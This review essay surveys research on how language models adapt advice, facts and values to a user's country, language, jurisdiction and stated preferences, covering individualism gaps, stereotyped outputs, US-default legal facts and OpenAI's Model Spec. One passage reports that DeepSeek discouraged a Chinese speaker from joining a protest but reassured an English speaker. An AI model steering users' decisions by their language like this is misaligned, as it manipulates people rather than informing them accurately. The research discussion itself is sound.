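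Another weakness, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, is that the judges are themselves language models and may share the individualist leanings of the models they score. The judges' scores correlated with each other at only 0.58.

Across all replies, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey benchmark for the user's country. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Stating the country reduces this gap, but most of it remains.

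### Being from a country, playing someone from it, and predicting its people

A user who writes "I am from Mexico" is telling the model about themselves, while a user who writes "Answer as a Mexican" is asking it to play a part. A developer could also ask for a forecast of what a Mexican would say.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a 2026 workshop study, compares these three framings with a prompt that gives only the language. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B each answered 101 World Values Survey questions under all four framings for 13 combinations of language and country, giving 21,008 answers in total.

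Mentioning the country often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards what people in the country say. Forecasts moved most clearly towards those people's answers for three of the four models, while role-play and statements about the user had weaker or less stable effects. The answers improved mostly on questions about religion, gender roles and material values about work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

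Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used role-play, while Jeripity Venkata used statements about the user, so any difference between their results could come from the framing alone.

A model that can predict that most Mexicans hold some view, but doesn't adopt the view when a user says "I am from Mexico", will get a low alignment score. This may not be a failure, because the user didn't ask for the majority's opinion.

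### Where the local language does help

For facts about a place, two studies seem to disagree about whether the local language is useful.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that language alone is a poor cue. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, as an American would. It correctly answered green when the question was about pumpkins in Japan, so it had the knowledge, but the Japanese language alone hadn't been enough to bring it out.

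To measure this, they gave seven models questions with two possible answers, usually one American and one from a country where people speak the other language. They tested Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali as well as English, and named the country with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Their main measure is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{English, country named}) - P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{local language, no country})$$

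The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. In more detailed tests, the local language alone produced the local answer 56% of the time for Turkey and 55% for Russia, barely better than chance. Naming the country raised these figures to 91% and 86%.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, reached a more favourable conclusion about local languages. They tested about 80 models on multiple-choice questions for 13 languages. Some questions needed local knowledge and others, such as general academic questions, did not. To separate knowledge of a region from fluency in its language, Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's ability $\theta$ in every condition and computed

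$$\text{knowledge gap} = (\theta_{\text{local questions, local language}} - \theta_{\text{local questions, English}}) - (\theta_{\text{neutral questions, local language}} - \theta_{\text{neutral questions, English}})$$

The second bracket measures how much using the language lowers the model's performance in general. Subtracting it leaves any advantage the local language has specifically for local questions.

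For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the fewest digital resources in the study, switching from English to the local language lowered ability by an average of 1.22 on neutral questions (the second bracket) but only 0.27 on local ones (the first), so the knowledge gap was 0.95. Because the scale is logarithmic, a model that gets a neutral question right half the time in English would get it right 23% of the time in the local language, compared with 43% for an equally hard local question. The model still does worse on local questions in the local language, but by much less than its general weakness in the language would predict.

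The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Even without the correction, the newest commercial models, whose performance drops least outside English, answered local questions better in the local language in most cases.

Part of this advantage could come from translation. Zhang and colleagues took the local questions from regional sources and had an AI model translate them into English. The neutral questions came from a test that was mostly translated from English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, local questions will be easier in the local language and neutral ones easier in English, which would also produce a positive knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the English translations and Zhang and colleagues kept only the good ones, so translation probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

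Both findings can hold because they compare different cells of the grid. Zhang and colleagues began every local question with "In" and the name of the country, in both languages. Suppose a model gives the right local answer this often:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 80% |
| Local language | 55% | 85% |

Veselovsky and colleagues would compare 80% with 55% and find that using the language works much worse than naming the country. Zhang and colleagues would compare 85% with 80% and find that the local language helps. The model needs the country to identify the place in question, and the language may then help it retrieve facts about that place.

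Neither study provides much evidence about values. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn did ask about values, and in their data the local language added almost nothing once the prompt named the nationality. A developer could therefore have good reason to look up Peruvian facts in Spanish without expecting the Spanish to make the model more accurate about what Peruvians believe.

### Caricatures

A model can overcorrect when a user names a country. Suppose a country's people average 5 on some question, and a model answers 8 by default and 1 when the user names the country. It has moved in the right direction, but it is now off by four points instead of three. In *Prompt and Prejudice*, Rajesh (2026) compared eight models with the people of eight countries and found that moving in the right direction and getting closer to people's answers didn't always coincide. Naming a country often helped, but how much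 varied greatly by country and model.

Naming the country may have made the advice worse for Japanese users. In Jeripity Venkata's study, the advice scored 4.23 when the user named no country and 3.50 after "I am from Japan" in English, which was further from Japan's survey benchmark of about 4.1. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models have absorbed an old stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, found something similar in older models, which mostly gave collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States, although the two countries had similar individualism scores.

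The human benchmarks are too unreliable to settle the matter. For four of the ten dilemmas, Jeripity Venkata's benchmark puts Japan at 5.00, the top of the scale. By the study's description of the scale, that would mean every Japanese respondent gave the most extreme answer. Two of the four are supposed to reflect attitudes to divorce, on which Japan scores 5.00 and Germany 2.35. Yet in the survey averages that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn report, Germans are slightly more accepting of divorce than Japanese people (7.4 against 6.8 out of 10). The Japanese result holds when Jeripity Venkata leaves out the dilemmas about marriage and gender, but Japan's benchmark is still 5.00 for two of the remaining seven, both about religion.

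Hofstede's scores don't help much either. The United States scores 60 for individualism in the version that Kharchenko and colleagues used, but 91 in the version in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, where Japan scores 46. Under the second version, more collectivist advice for Japan would look like accurate adaptation.

Other caricatures are obvious without a benchmark. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn report that Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, gave its ideal job as organising bike tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". In Kharchenko and colleagues' study, Llama 3 was asked to advise an Italian parent whose children were fighting over toys. Its answer opened with "Amico mio!" and continued in a mixture of Italian and mock-Shakespearean English. The prompt partly invited this by telling the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly"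 from Italy.

Naming a country also makes answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with and without a statement of where the user lives. With the statement, the stories resembled each other more in all five models they compared, although the increase was small (from 0.317 to 0.324 on a similarity scale for GPT-4o, and from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B). A model acting as judge also rated them as more stereotypical.

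A more capable model may not handle a label with more subtlety. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested how strongly models associate a Dutch street language with names from particular ethnic groups. Stating the ethnic groups and language varieties in the prompt increased the stereotyped associations, especially in larger models, where the associations came close to the maximum. These were ethnic labels, so the result may not apply to countries.

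Veselovsky and colleagues tried a way around the problem that changes the model's internal state instead of the prompt. They recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) with and without sentences such as "I live in Turkey", and took the average difference, $v$. They then added a multiple of it while the model wrote:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the normal activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For Turkey, this raised the share of local answers from 56% to about 70%, still well short of the 91% from naming the country. But the stories stayed nearly as varied as without any label, and the judge found them less stereotypical than those from prompts that named the country. The technique needs access to the model's internals, which rules out ordinary users and most companies that build on someone else's model.

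### When the user disagrees with the country

Even an accurate picture of a country describes only its average, and people within it differ a great deal. The problem is worst for advice, because people often ask for it when they are in conflict with those around them.

Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas show this, since most of the users in them are at odds with their family or community. In one, a woman who married six months ago writes that her husband and both families expect her to give up her job, but she doesn't want to. In another, a user who has had severe anxiety for almost a year writes, "I genuinely need help." A doctor has recommended therapy, but the family says outside help would bring shame.

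The study compares the model's advice to the woman with national average views on gender roles, and its advice about therapy with the average importance of religion. In the worked example, a reply to the Indian woman that scores 3.9 counts as 1.82 points too individualist, so the model would have to lean towards her husband's side to score well. In a religious country, the model would score better on the question from the user with anxiety if it gave more weight to the family's objection to treatment.

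The gap of 0.76 points means that the models' advice differed from what the users' compatriots think on average. These users had already said that they differed from their compatriots too, so the gap doesn't show that the models gave them bad advice. Jeripity Venkata accepts that the study measures how models behave, not what users from those countries want.

A short sentence naming the user's country can change a model's advice considerably. For India, the English advice averaged 3.05 with "I am from India", against 4.23 in the baseline without a country. Her country doesn't show whether the woman wants to keep her job, which she states separately. A model that gives her more family-centred advice because of it is weighing a weak clue about her values against a direct statement of what she wants.

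### Birth, residence and identity

The experiments' prompts describe several different facts about a user, though the experiments treat them all as "the user's country." Jeripity Venkata's users are "from" a country, while Veselovsky and colleagues' users "live in" one. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's prompts name a nationality. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn describe it, the model plays an average person who was born in a country and lives there.

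For most people these all refer to the same country. But an Iraqi who has lived in Stockholm for twenty years can truthfully write "I am from Iraq" or "I live in Sweden", and a model that responds to the country label could give her different advice depending on which she writes. Her children might say they are from Sweden, Iraq or both. The nurse in Los Angeles, whose parents came from Oaxaca, could truthfully mention the United States or Mexico in a question about her mother.

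None of these experiments tests a prompt that names two countries, such as "I was born in Iraq and live in Sweden", though one could easily be added to the four-cell design. A good answer would use Swedish prices for care homes and Swedish rules on who pays. It might also draw on Iraqi norms to explain what the woman's relatives expect, but the prompt wouldn't show which of those expectations she shares.

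A user's reason for mentioning a country also matters. Someone who writes "I live in Peru" may only want prices in soles. If the model then shifts its answers about marriage towards the average Peruvian view, it is using the information in a way the user didn't intend.

### Guessing the country

Most users don't name a country, so a model might try to infer it from other clues, such as the user's name. Rajesh tested names and found that they changed the models' answers but were less reliable than a stated country. This is as one would expect, since a man called Mohammed Hassan could live in Cairo or come from a family that has lived in Manchester for three generations.

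A network address shows roughly where a connection reaches the internet, which may be a hotel or a company server in another country. Even an accurate location only shows where someone is today, not where they grew up or which country they feel they belong to.

Models can also adapt to a country when nobody intended them to. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single word before their questions, such as a local dish, currency or city, much of the difference between naming the country and using only its language disappeared. This is useful when a Turkish user mentions lira, but a Canadian who mentions lira while planning a holiday in Istanbul could get an answer meant for someone who lives there.

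A user who names a country knows that the model has this information and can correct the model if its answer goes wrong. If the model guesses the country instead, the user may never find out.

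## Adapting to the country whose laws and facts apply

The nurse in Los Angeles may want to know how much unpaid leave her employer must give her to look after her mother. The answer depends on federal and California law, regardless of her views on family duty or the language she asks in. A model that misjudges her values gives her slanted advice, but if it applies Mexican leave rules, its answer is false and she could lose her job by relying on it.

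Jurisdiction also avoids the problem of disagreement within a country. Even a correct guess about a user's country leaves most of the variance in values unexplained, but the emergency phone number has no such variance. It is 112 for everyone in Spain, so knowing the country settles the answer. (Some rules also depend on the state, or on a person's age or immigration status.)

Models get the country wrong in practice. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a magazine report about accountants correcting AI tax guidance that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers. It also cites a guide to British employment disputes that warns of chatbots applying foreign law. These are only anecdotes, so Wang and Suresh ran an audit to find out which country's rules a model uses when the user doesn't name one.

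### Whose rules a model assumes

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote matching English and Chinese versions. They tested seven models, four from American developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese developers (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat).

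They also varied the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. One condition had no system prompt. Another told the model, "You are a helpful assistant. Answer the question directly and concisely." The third told it to answer directly and give only one answer. This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers. An annotator labelled each answer by the country whose rules it used, without seeing which model had written it. An answer that mentioned the IRS, for example, counted as American. A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed on 83% of them.

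Pooling the seven models gives these shares:

| System prompt | English prompt, US rules | English prompt, several countries or none | Chinese prompt, Chinese rules | Chinese prompt, several countries or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Helpful assistant | 25.2% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| Only one answer | 74.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Models rarely used Chinese rules when answering English prompts or American rules when answering Chinese prompts. Each happened in fewer than 2% of answers. The developer's nationality made little difference, and the American models used American rules in only 0.7% of their answers to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed the same pattern under all three system prompts.

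Wang and Suresh conclude that pressure to give one answer makes models commit to one country. That is clearly true in English, where the share of answers tied to a single country rose from 28% with no system prompt to 91% under that pressure. In Chinese it rose only from 52% to 57%, and among the three Chinese models it fell from 63% to 53%. Without that pressure, a Chinese speaker living abroad is more likely than an English speaker to get the wrong country's rules, because the models usually answered English prompts by comparing countries or giving general principles.

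Assuming Chinese rules is often a reasonable guess, since most people who write in Chinese live in China. It is a worse guess for American companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so their Chinese-language users are more likely than other Chinese writers to live in Singapore, Taiwan or Vancouver. A wrong guess also mostly harms migrants, who often know too little about the local system to notice the mistake.

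The audit can't show that language alone causes the pattern, and Wang and Suresh don't claim that it does. They can't separate the effect of language from those of translated wording, training data, human feedback during training, or hidden instructions that a provider may add for certain regions. The wording is especially suspect because the Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One prompt also includes the term *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), a specific procedure in mainland Chinese law. The models may therefore have been responding partly to clues about the place. Running the same test in traditional characters with Taiwanese legal terms would help show how much these clues matter.

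The prompts are also bare phrases, whereas people with a real problem tend to mention details and ask follow-up questions. Wang and Suresh therefore use the 60 prompts to expose a model's default, and don't estimate how often users receive the wrong country's rules.

### When many countries share the language

Google researchers tested the same problem with more languages and simpler facts in *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman et al., 2026). Their test set, LocQA, has 44 questions, such as what the legal drinking age is, when the fiscal year starts and what shape a stop sign has. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for the countries paired with each language. The 49 pairs of language and country, which the researchers call locales, give 44 × 49 = 2,156 questions with answers. The United States, Canada and Switzerland each appear under two languages.

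The researchers asked 32 models the questions without naming a country. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified which countries' answers each response contained. People who checked 80 of its judgments agreed with 92% of them.

LocQA has two measures of bias. The first, global bias, shows how much more often a model gives the American answer than the facts justify:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}} - P_{\text{exp}}$$

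Here $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the model's response includes the American answer, and $P_{\text{exp}}$ is the average share of the language's countries in which that answer is correct. Take four questions in Portuguese, for which LocQA has two countries, Brazil and Portugal. Suppose the American answer is correct in both countries on one question, in Brazil alone on another, and in neither on the other two. Then $P_{\text{exp}}$ is $(1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375$. If the model includes the American answer on three of the four questions, $P_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.75 and the global bias is $0.75 - 0.375 = 0.375$.

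The second measure, regional bias, compares countries that share a language. For a country $c$ it is

$$B_R(c) = \frac{\text{share of the model's correct matches that belong to } c}{\text{share expected if the model picked a country at random each time}}$$

Suppose ten questions have different answers in Brazil and Portugal, and the model gives the Brazilian answer eight times and the Portuguese answer twice. Each country's score is its share of the answers, 0.8 or 0.2, divided by the 0.5 expected from random choice, so Brazil scores 1.6 and Portugal 0.4. A score above 1 means the model favours that country.

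#### The American answer

On average across the models, 50% of non-English responses included the American answer, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a global bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Much of this bias is less serious than it sounds. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. In another 8.7%, it chose an answer valid in the United States and in some of the language's countries but not in others. For example, a model answered a Spanish question about the emergency number with 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number. The American answer replaced the local one entirely in only 6.5% of responses, as when a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the date of the American one.

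The largest group may not contain any errors. One example is a response to a Korean question about the user's international phone code. The model said that the code depends on where the user is, and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues count the American code as a gratuitous insertion, but a Korean speaker in Los Angeles needs it. LocQA lists the United States as a place where people speak Spanish but not as one where they speak Korean, so the benchmark is partly based on the assumption that language reveals location.

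The results for individual topics are also easy to misread. The "Law" category has one of the lowest global biases, 0.05, but it contains only three questions, about jaywalking fines, paid holiday and pepper spray. Other legal matters, such as the drinking age and parental leave, are in "State and Country", which has the highest bias, 0.30.

#### Large and small countries

Within a language, the models consistently favoured some countries over others:

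| Language | Over-represented | Under-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | United States, Spain, Mexico, Argentina | Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua, El Salvador |
| French | France | Haiti, DR Congo, Mali |
| English | United States | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia |

Countries with more speakers of the language tended to score higher. A country with ten times as many speakers scores about 0.19 higher on average, and the correlation between score and the logarithm of the number of speakers is 0.64. Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the models as "demographic probability engines". But the number of speakers explains only about 41% of the variation in scores. DR Congo has tens of millions of French speakers and still scores poorly, which suggests that wealth or the amount of text online matters too.

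The regional measure could exaggerate some of these results because it can make a complete response look biased towards a country with an unusual rule. Suppose two of three countries share an answer and the third has its own. A model that picked a country at random each time would give them 40%, 40% and 20% of the matches. A model that lists both answers gives each country a third. Relative to the random shares, the two countries that share an answer then score 0.83 and the third scores 1.67. This could inflate the Spanish-language scores of Spain and the United States, whose rules often differ from those in Latin America.

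#### Opposite effects of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning teaches a model that only continues text how to respond to requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning, giving both versions three neutral examples to show the untuned ones the format. Tuning raised the global bias in every model family and usually lowered the regional bias.

They attribute both effects to longer lists, since tuned models gave more answers per question. If a model lists both the Brazilian and the Portuguese answer to all ten questions in the example above, both countries score 1 and the regional bias disappears. If it also adds the American answer for comparison, the global bias rises. Models whose lists grew more also gained more global bias (correlation 0.95). The link between longer lists and lower regional bias is much weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance.

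Mor-Lan and colleagues call the increase in global bias a "Cultural Alignment Tax". That name seems harsh, since the increase may often be an improvement. A woman in Lisbon can pick out her own country's answer if she gets the Brazilian, Portuguese and American ones, each labeled with its country, but not if she gets only the Brazilian one. Adding answers does harm when the list leaves out her country or doesn't show which country each answer applies to.

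In a further test, the researchers named the country before the question, for example "Locale: Mexico". Among models that got more than 70% of answers right, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their errors (a correlation of 0.64). These models may still give the American answer less often, because they make fewer errors overall. For example, if one model makes 100 errors, of which 20 are American answers, and another makes 10, of which 5 are, the second has a larger American share (50% rather than 20%) but fewer American answers.

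Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that LocQA tests facts, not values. A model could give the correct emergency number for every country in Latin America and still fail to predict a Bolivian user's views on care homes.

### Newcomers to Canada

A user can name the right country and still get a worse answer because of the language they write in. In *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024) asked GPT-3.5 in 32 languages: "As a newcomer to Canada, what vaccines should my children get?" They compared the answers with a Canadian government list of 11 vaccines. The model named ten of them in English, seven in Chinese, five in Arabic, three in Hindi, one in Thai and none in Tamil. In Igbo, it wrote about children's books and birth control.

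GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models lose much less quality outside English. But the test shows why checking for the right country isn't enough. A Tamil-speaking family in Toronto needs the same list as their English-speaking neighbours, and a model can give them a worse one even when its answer is correctly based on Canada.

The same researchers also found a case where the model's answers depended too much on the user's country of origin, although the question was about jobs in Canada. They told the model that the user was a newcomer to Canada with five years of work experience and asked what jobs the user could get, changing only the country of origin. For people from the Philippines, Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Mexico and Venezuela, the suggested jobs had an average median salary of $46,000. For people from New Zealand, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, it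 was $66,000. In health care, the model suggested jobs such as nursing assistant to the first group and nurse to the second. Canada may recognise some foreign qualifications more readily than others, but the question mentioned no qualification or profession.

### Medical questions

Medical answers mix facts that hold everywhere, such as how a drug works, with rules that depend on the health system, such as the screening guidelines that Bui and colleagues mention. If a patient moves from Munich to Boston, the rules that apply to her may change. If she stays in Munich but switches from German to English, the answer should still give the same facts and rules.

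Many medical benchmarks ignore the distinction. Bui and colleagues describe two that translate a Spanish medical licensing exam into other languages and keep the Spanish doctors' answers as correct. This is fine for questions about anatomy, but if a question depends on a Spanish guideline, the benchmark will mark down a model that gives a French user the French guideline.

A benchmark can also penalise answers that are right for the user's country. In another study they review, researchers used OpenAI's HealthBench to grade a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on reproductive health. The grading penalised dietary advice suited to India because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and rejected breastfeeding advice for leaving out American federal law.

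Traditional medicine is harder to classify. One of the papers Bui and colleagues review criticises medical models for defaulting to Western treatments in African settings, where it estimates that about 80% of people rely on herbal medicine for primary care. The country affects which treatments a local clinic offers, but not whether a herb is effective or dangerous in combination with a drug. Patients also differ in how much they trust the herb, and a model can't tell this from a patient's language or health system.

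Bui and colleagues' survey may understate how much professionals agree that answers should follow local rules. Among the medical professionals surveyed, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States preferred the same answer in every language. The alternative was to adapt to the "cultural framework of the language used", not to the patient's health system. A doctor in Munich could reject that option and still want a Turkish-speaking patient there to hear about German guidelines.

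Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates questions whose answers should stay the same from those whose answers should vary. They also found no evidence on whether patients do better with consistent or adapted answers.

### How far the law can guide values

Laws are public, so developers can look them up and users can check the model's answers about them. Developers may be tempted to infer users' values from jurisdiction too, assuming that people disapprove of what their country forbids.

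A model that infers public opinion from a country's laws can get it badly wrong. In the World Values Survey, 56% of Iraqis and 95% of Jordanians rejected homosexuality. Yet Iraq's parliament made same-sex relations punishable by 10 to 15 years in prison in 2024, while Jordan's penal code has not criminalized them since 1951. Judging by these laws, the model would conclude that Iraqis reject homosexuality more than Jordanians do, the opposite of what the survey found. The survey took place before the Iraqi law, but opinion would have had to shift enormously to reverse a gap of almost 40 points. Laws can come from a colonial code, a small political elite or a parliament that sat before most of today's residents were born, so they may be weak evidence of what residents now believe.

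Even where most residents agree with a law, the user may be the person it punishes. The law conflicts with the values of a gay man in Baghdad, or of someone who has left Islam in a country where that is a crime, yet they need accurate legal information more than almost anyone else. A model that used the jurisdiction only for facts could help them stay safe, but one that also took its values from the law would give answers that favor the people they are hiding from.

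Many users are also subject to several sets of laws. The nurse lives under both federal and Californian law, which contradict each other on cannabis, and if her mother owns a house in Oaxaca, Mexican law will matter when they sell it. An Iraqi living in Stockholm with his boyfriend is under Swedish law at home, but the couple need to know Iraqi law before they visit Baghdad together. The relevant jurisdiction therefore depends on the question, not just on his residence or nationality. If the model's values followed the jurisdiction, it would approve of his relationship when he asked about renting a flat in Stockholm and condemn it when he asked about the trip.

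### Reporting a law and endorsing it

A model can tell users what the law is without adopting the moral view behind it. "Iraq punishes same-sex relations with up to 15 years in prison" reports the law and is true whatever the speaker thinks of it. The advice "Don't share a hotel room in Baghdad" treats the law only as a source of danger, so someone who considers the law unjust could give it. "Your relationship is wrong", however, endorses the moral view behind the law.

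One way to check whether a model endorses a law is to imagine that the country repeals it overnight. The model's description of the law should change, and so should its safety advice if the danger has really gone. Its moral judgment should stay the same, because a vote in parliament is not evidence about whether two people's relationship is wrong. If a model had judged such couples more harshly once Iraq passed its law, it would have been basing its moral judgment on the statute.

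The same distinction applies to the question about the mother. California's Family Code requires adults to support a parent in need as far as they are able. The nurse should know this if her mother runs out of money. But this duty of financial support doesn't settle whether her mother should move in with her, let alone whether a good daughter would want that.

A change in the law can change which actions are right without changing the underlying value. Driving on the left is right in Britain and reckless in France, and it would become right in France if the country switched sides, but the value in both countries is that people shouldn't endanger others. Taxes are similar, if people have a duty to pay their share and the law determines how much that is. A ban on same-sex relationships doesn't specify how to act on a shared value, although its defenders would dispute this. A developer who wants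 a model to treat the two kinds of law differently is making a moral judgment, and can't leave it to the jurisdiction.

A model can also slant a report by choosing what to mention. In Piper's test, DeepSeek tried to talk a Chinese speaker out of joining a protest against labour laws but reassured an English speaker. The legal risk depends on where users live, so speakers of either language need to hear about it if they live in Beijing but don't need a warning about Chinese police if they live in Vancouver. DeepSeek would have respected the user's decision if it had described the risk accurately instead of varying its encouragement with the language.

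### OpenAI's rules on local law and custom

Some laws bind the company that offers a model as well as its users, for example by banning certain content. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a post about country-specific versions of its models, sets out what such laws may change. In ChatGPT, localization "may affect language or tone" but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a legal requirement forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything OpenAI adds.

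This is close to the distinction between reporting and endorsing, but tone can carry a judgment too. The sentence about Iraqi prison terms can present the same facts as a friendly warning or as a reproach. The post also states that locally relevant AI should respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values", which are often much harder to identify than laws. Other limits apply to every deployment, including those that OpenAI builds with governments. For example, OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, so a local law could not justify using them to hunt for gay users.

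The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), promised additional transparency when the company significantly changes a model's behaviour "due to local laws", especially where human rights are at stake. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026, which its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes as organised around five values. Mowshowitz compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

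The new version gives more attention to custom. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care, one of the five values, includes following relevant social and professional norms, and OpenAI added a default on following such social norms. Models should still be objective by default, according to a Taiwanese news report, 林's *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses the user prefers it. This would rule out giving someone more conservative moral advice just because they write in Arabic.

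These rules describe OpenAI's aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Following "relevant" norms also requires knowing whose norms are relevant. When the nurse writes in Spanish about her mother, the model can tell from her jurisdiction which leave rules to use, but not whether the expectations of her relatives in Oaxaca or those of her colleagues in Los Angeles matter more to her.

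## Adapting to what users say they want, and when to ask them

The nurse in Los Angeles can tell the model whose expectations matter to her. If she writes, "My relatives in Oaxaca will judge me whatever I do, and I've stopped minding", the model doesn't have to classify her as Mexican or Californian and assume she holds that group's average view. She is also the one who has to live with the answer. But this helps only if she states her preference and the model uses it well.

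### How a preference reaches the model

The simplest way for users to say what they want is to write it in the conversation. What they write there concerns the question at hand, and they can correct it in their next message. Many chatbots also let users save standing instructions, which the software adds to every new conversation. Others have a memory feature that extracts notes from past chats and adds them to later ones.

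Memory is the least explicit of these, because users may not know what it contains. The nurse may have written "The user looks after her mother" herself, and the model may have inferred "The user puts family first" from it. The model would then be inferring her values again, from her chat history instead of her language.

### How far people differ from their group

Some of the best evidence on individual differences comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they wanted from an AI, then talked to 21 models about subjects they chose and rated the replies from 1 to 100.

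Groups differed, with one Llama model ranking seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall. But individuals also disagreed when they had asked nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked. Even within the United States, the most popular model would be a participant's favourite only 45% of the time if shown with three others picked at random.

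Participants also disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. They rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with much less disagreement. A product that adjusts its moral advice for everybody therefore does something many users don't want, even if it guesses their values correctly.

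All the participants spoke English, so PRISM can't show how much Arabic or Spanish speakers disagree when they write in their own languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a newer dataset in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including French, Portuguese and Hindi. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it easier to separate disagreement between people from differences between prompts.

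Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much different kinds of information help to predict one person's ratings. Their measure is the drop in prediction error when a model learns something about the rater:

$$I = H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item}) - H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item, information about the rater})$$

where $H$ is the average error (log loss) on people the model hasn't seen before. The information could be demographic, such as age and ethnicity. It could be a sample of the person's earlier ratings, or a short description of their values that another model had written after reading those ratings.

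The earlier ratings helped most. The descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in those ratings on the four largest datasets, and beat demographics on four of the five datasets that had both. The exception was an American opinion survey, where political affiliation predicted a lot. The comparison somewhat favours the descriptions, because they came from the same kind of task as the ratings they predicted. A few sentences can capture much of what distinguishes a person, but the raters didn't write the descriptions, and users may not manage to write such sentences themselves.

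### Whether models follow stated values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, come closest to testing this on advice. They used questionnaires in which 959 Americans had rated how much they resembled various described people. Each person's answers give a profile of scores for 19 values from a framework by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, relative to that person's own average. They picked 152 very different profiles and had models answer dilemmas in which two values conflict.

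Not every value matters for every question, so they computed

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

where $u_v$ is how much the user cares about value $v$ and $r_v$ is the value's relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose the nurse scores 0.9 on caring for people close to her, 0.4 on independence and −0.7 on achievement, and the relevance of these to her question is 1, 1 and 0.5. The products are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.35. The prompt would then tell the model to favour care and independence and to play down achievement.

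The table gives the correlation between the user's ranking of the relevant values and the ranking expressed in the advice.

| What the prompt contained about the user | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 0.214 |
| Only the values that mattered for the question | 0.372 | 0.354 |

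Stating the user's demographics hardly helped. Stating their values helped a great deal, and stating fewer of them helped even more. Combining the targeted prompt with extra training for each value raised Llama's figure to 0.522.

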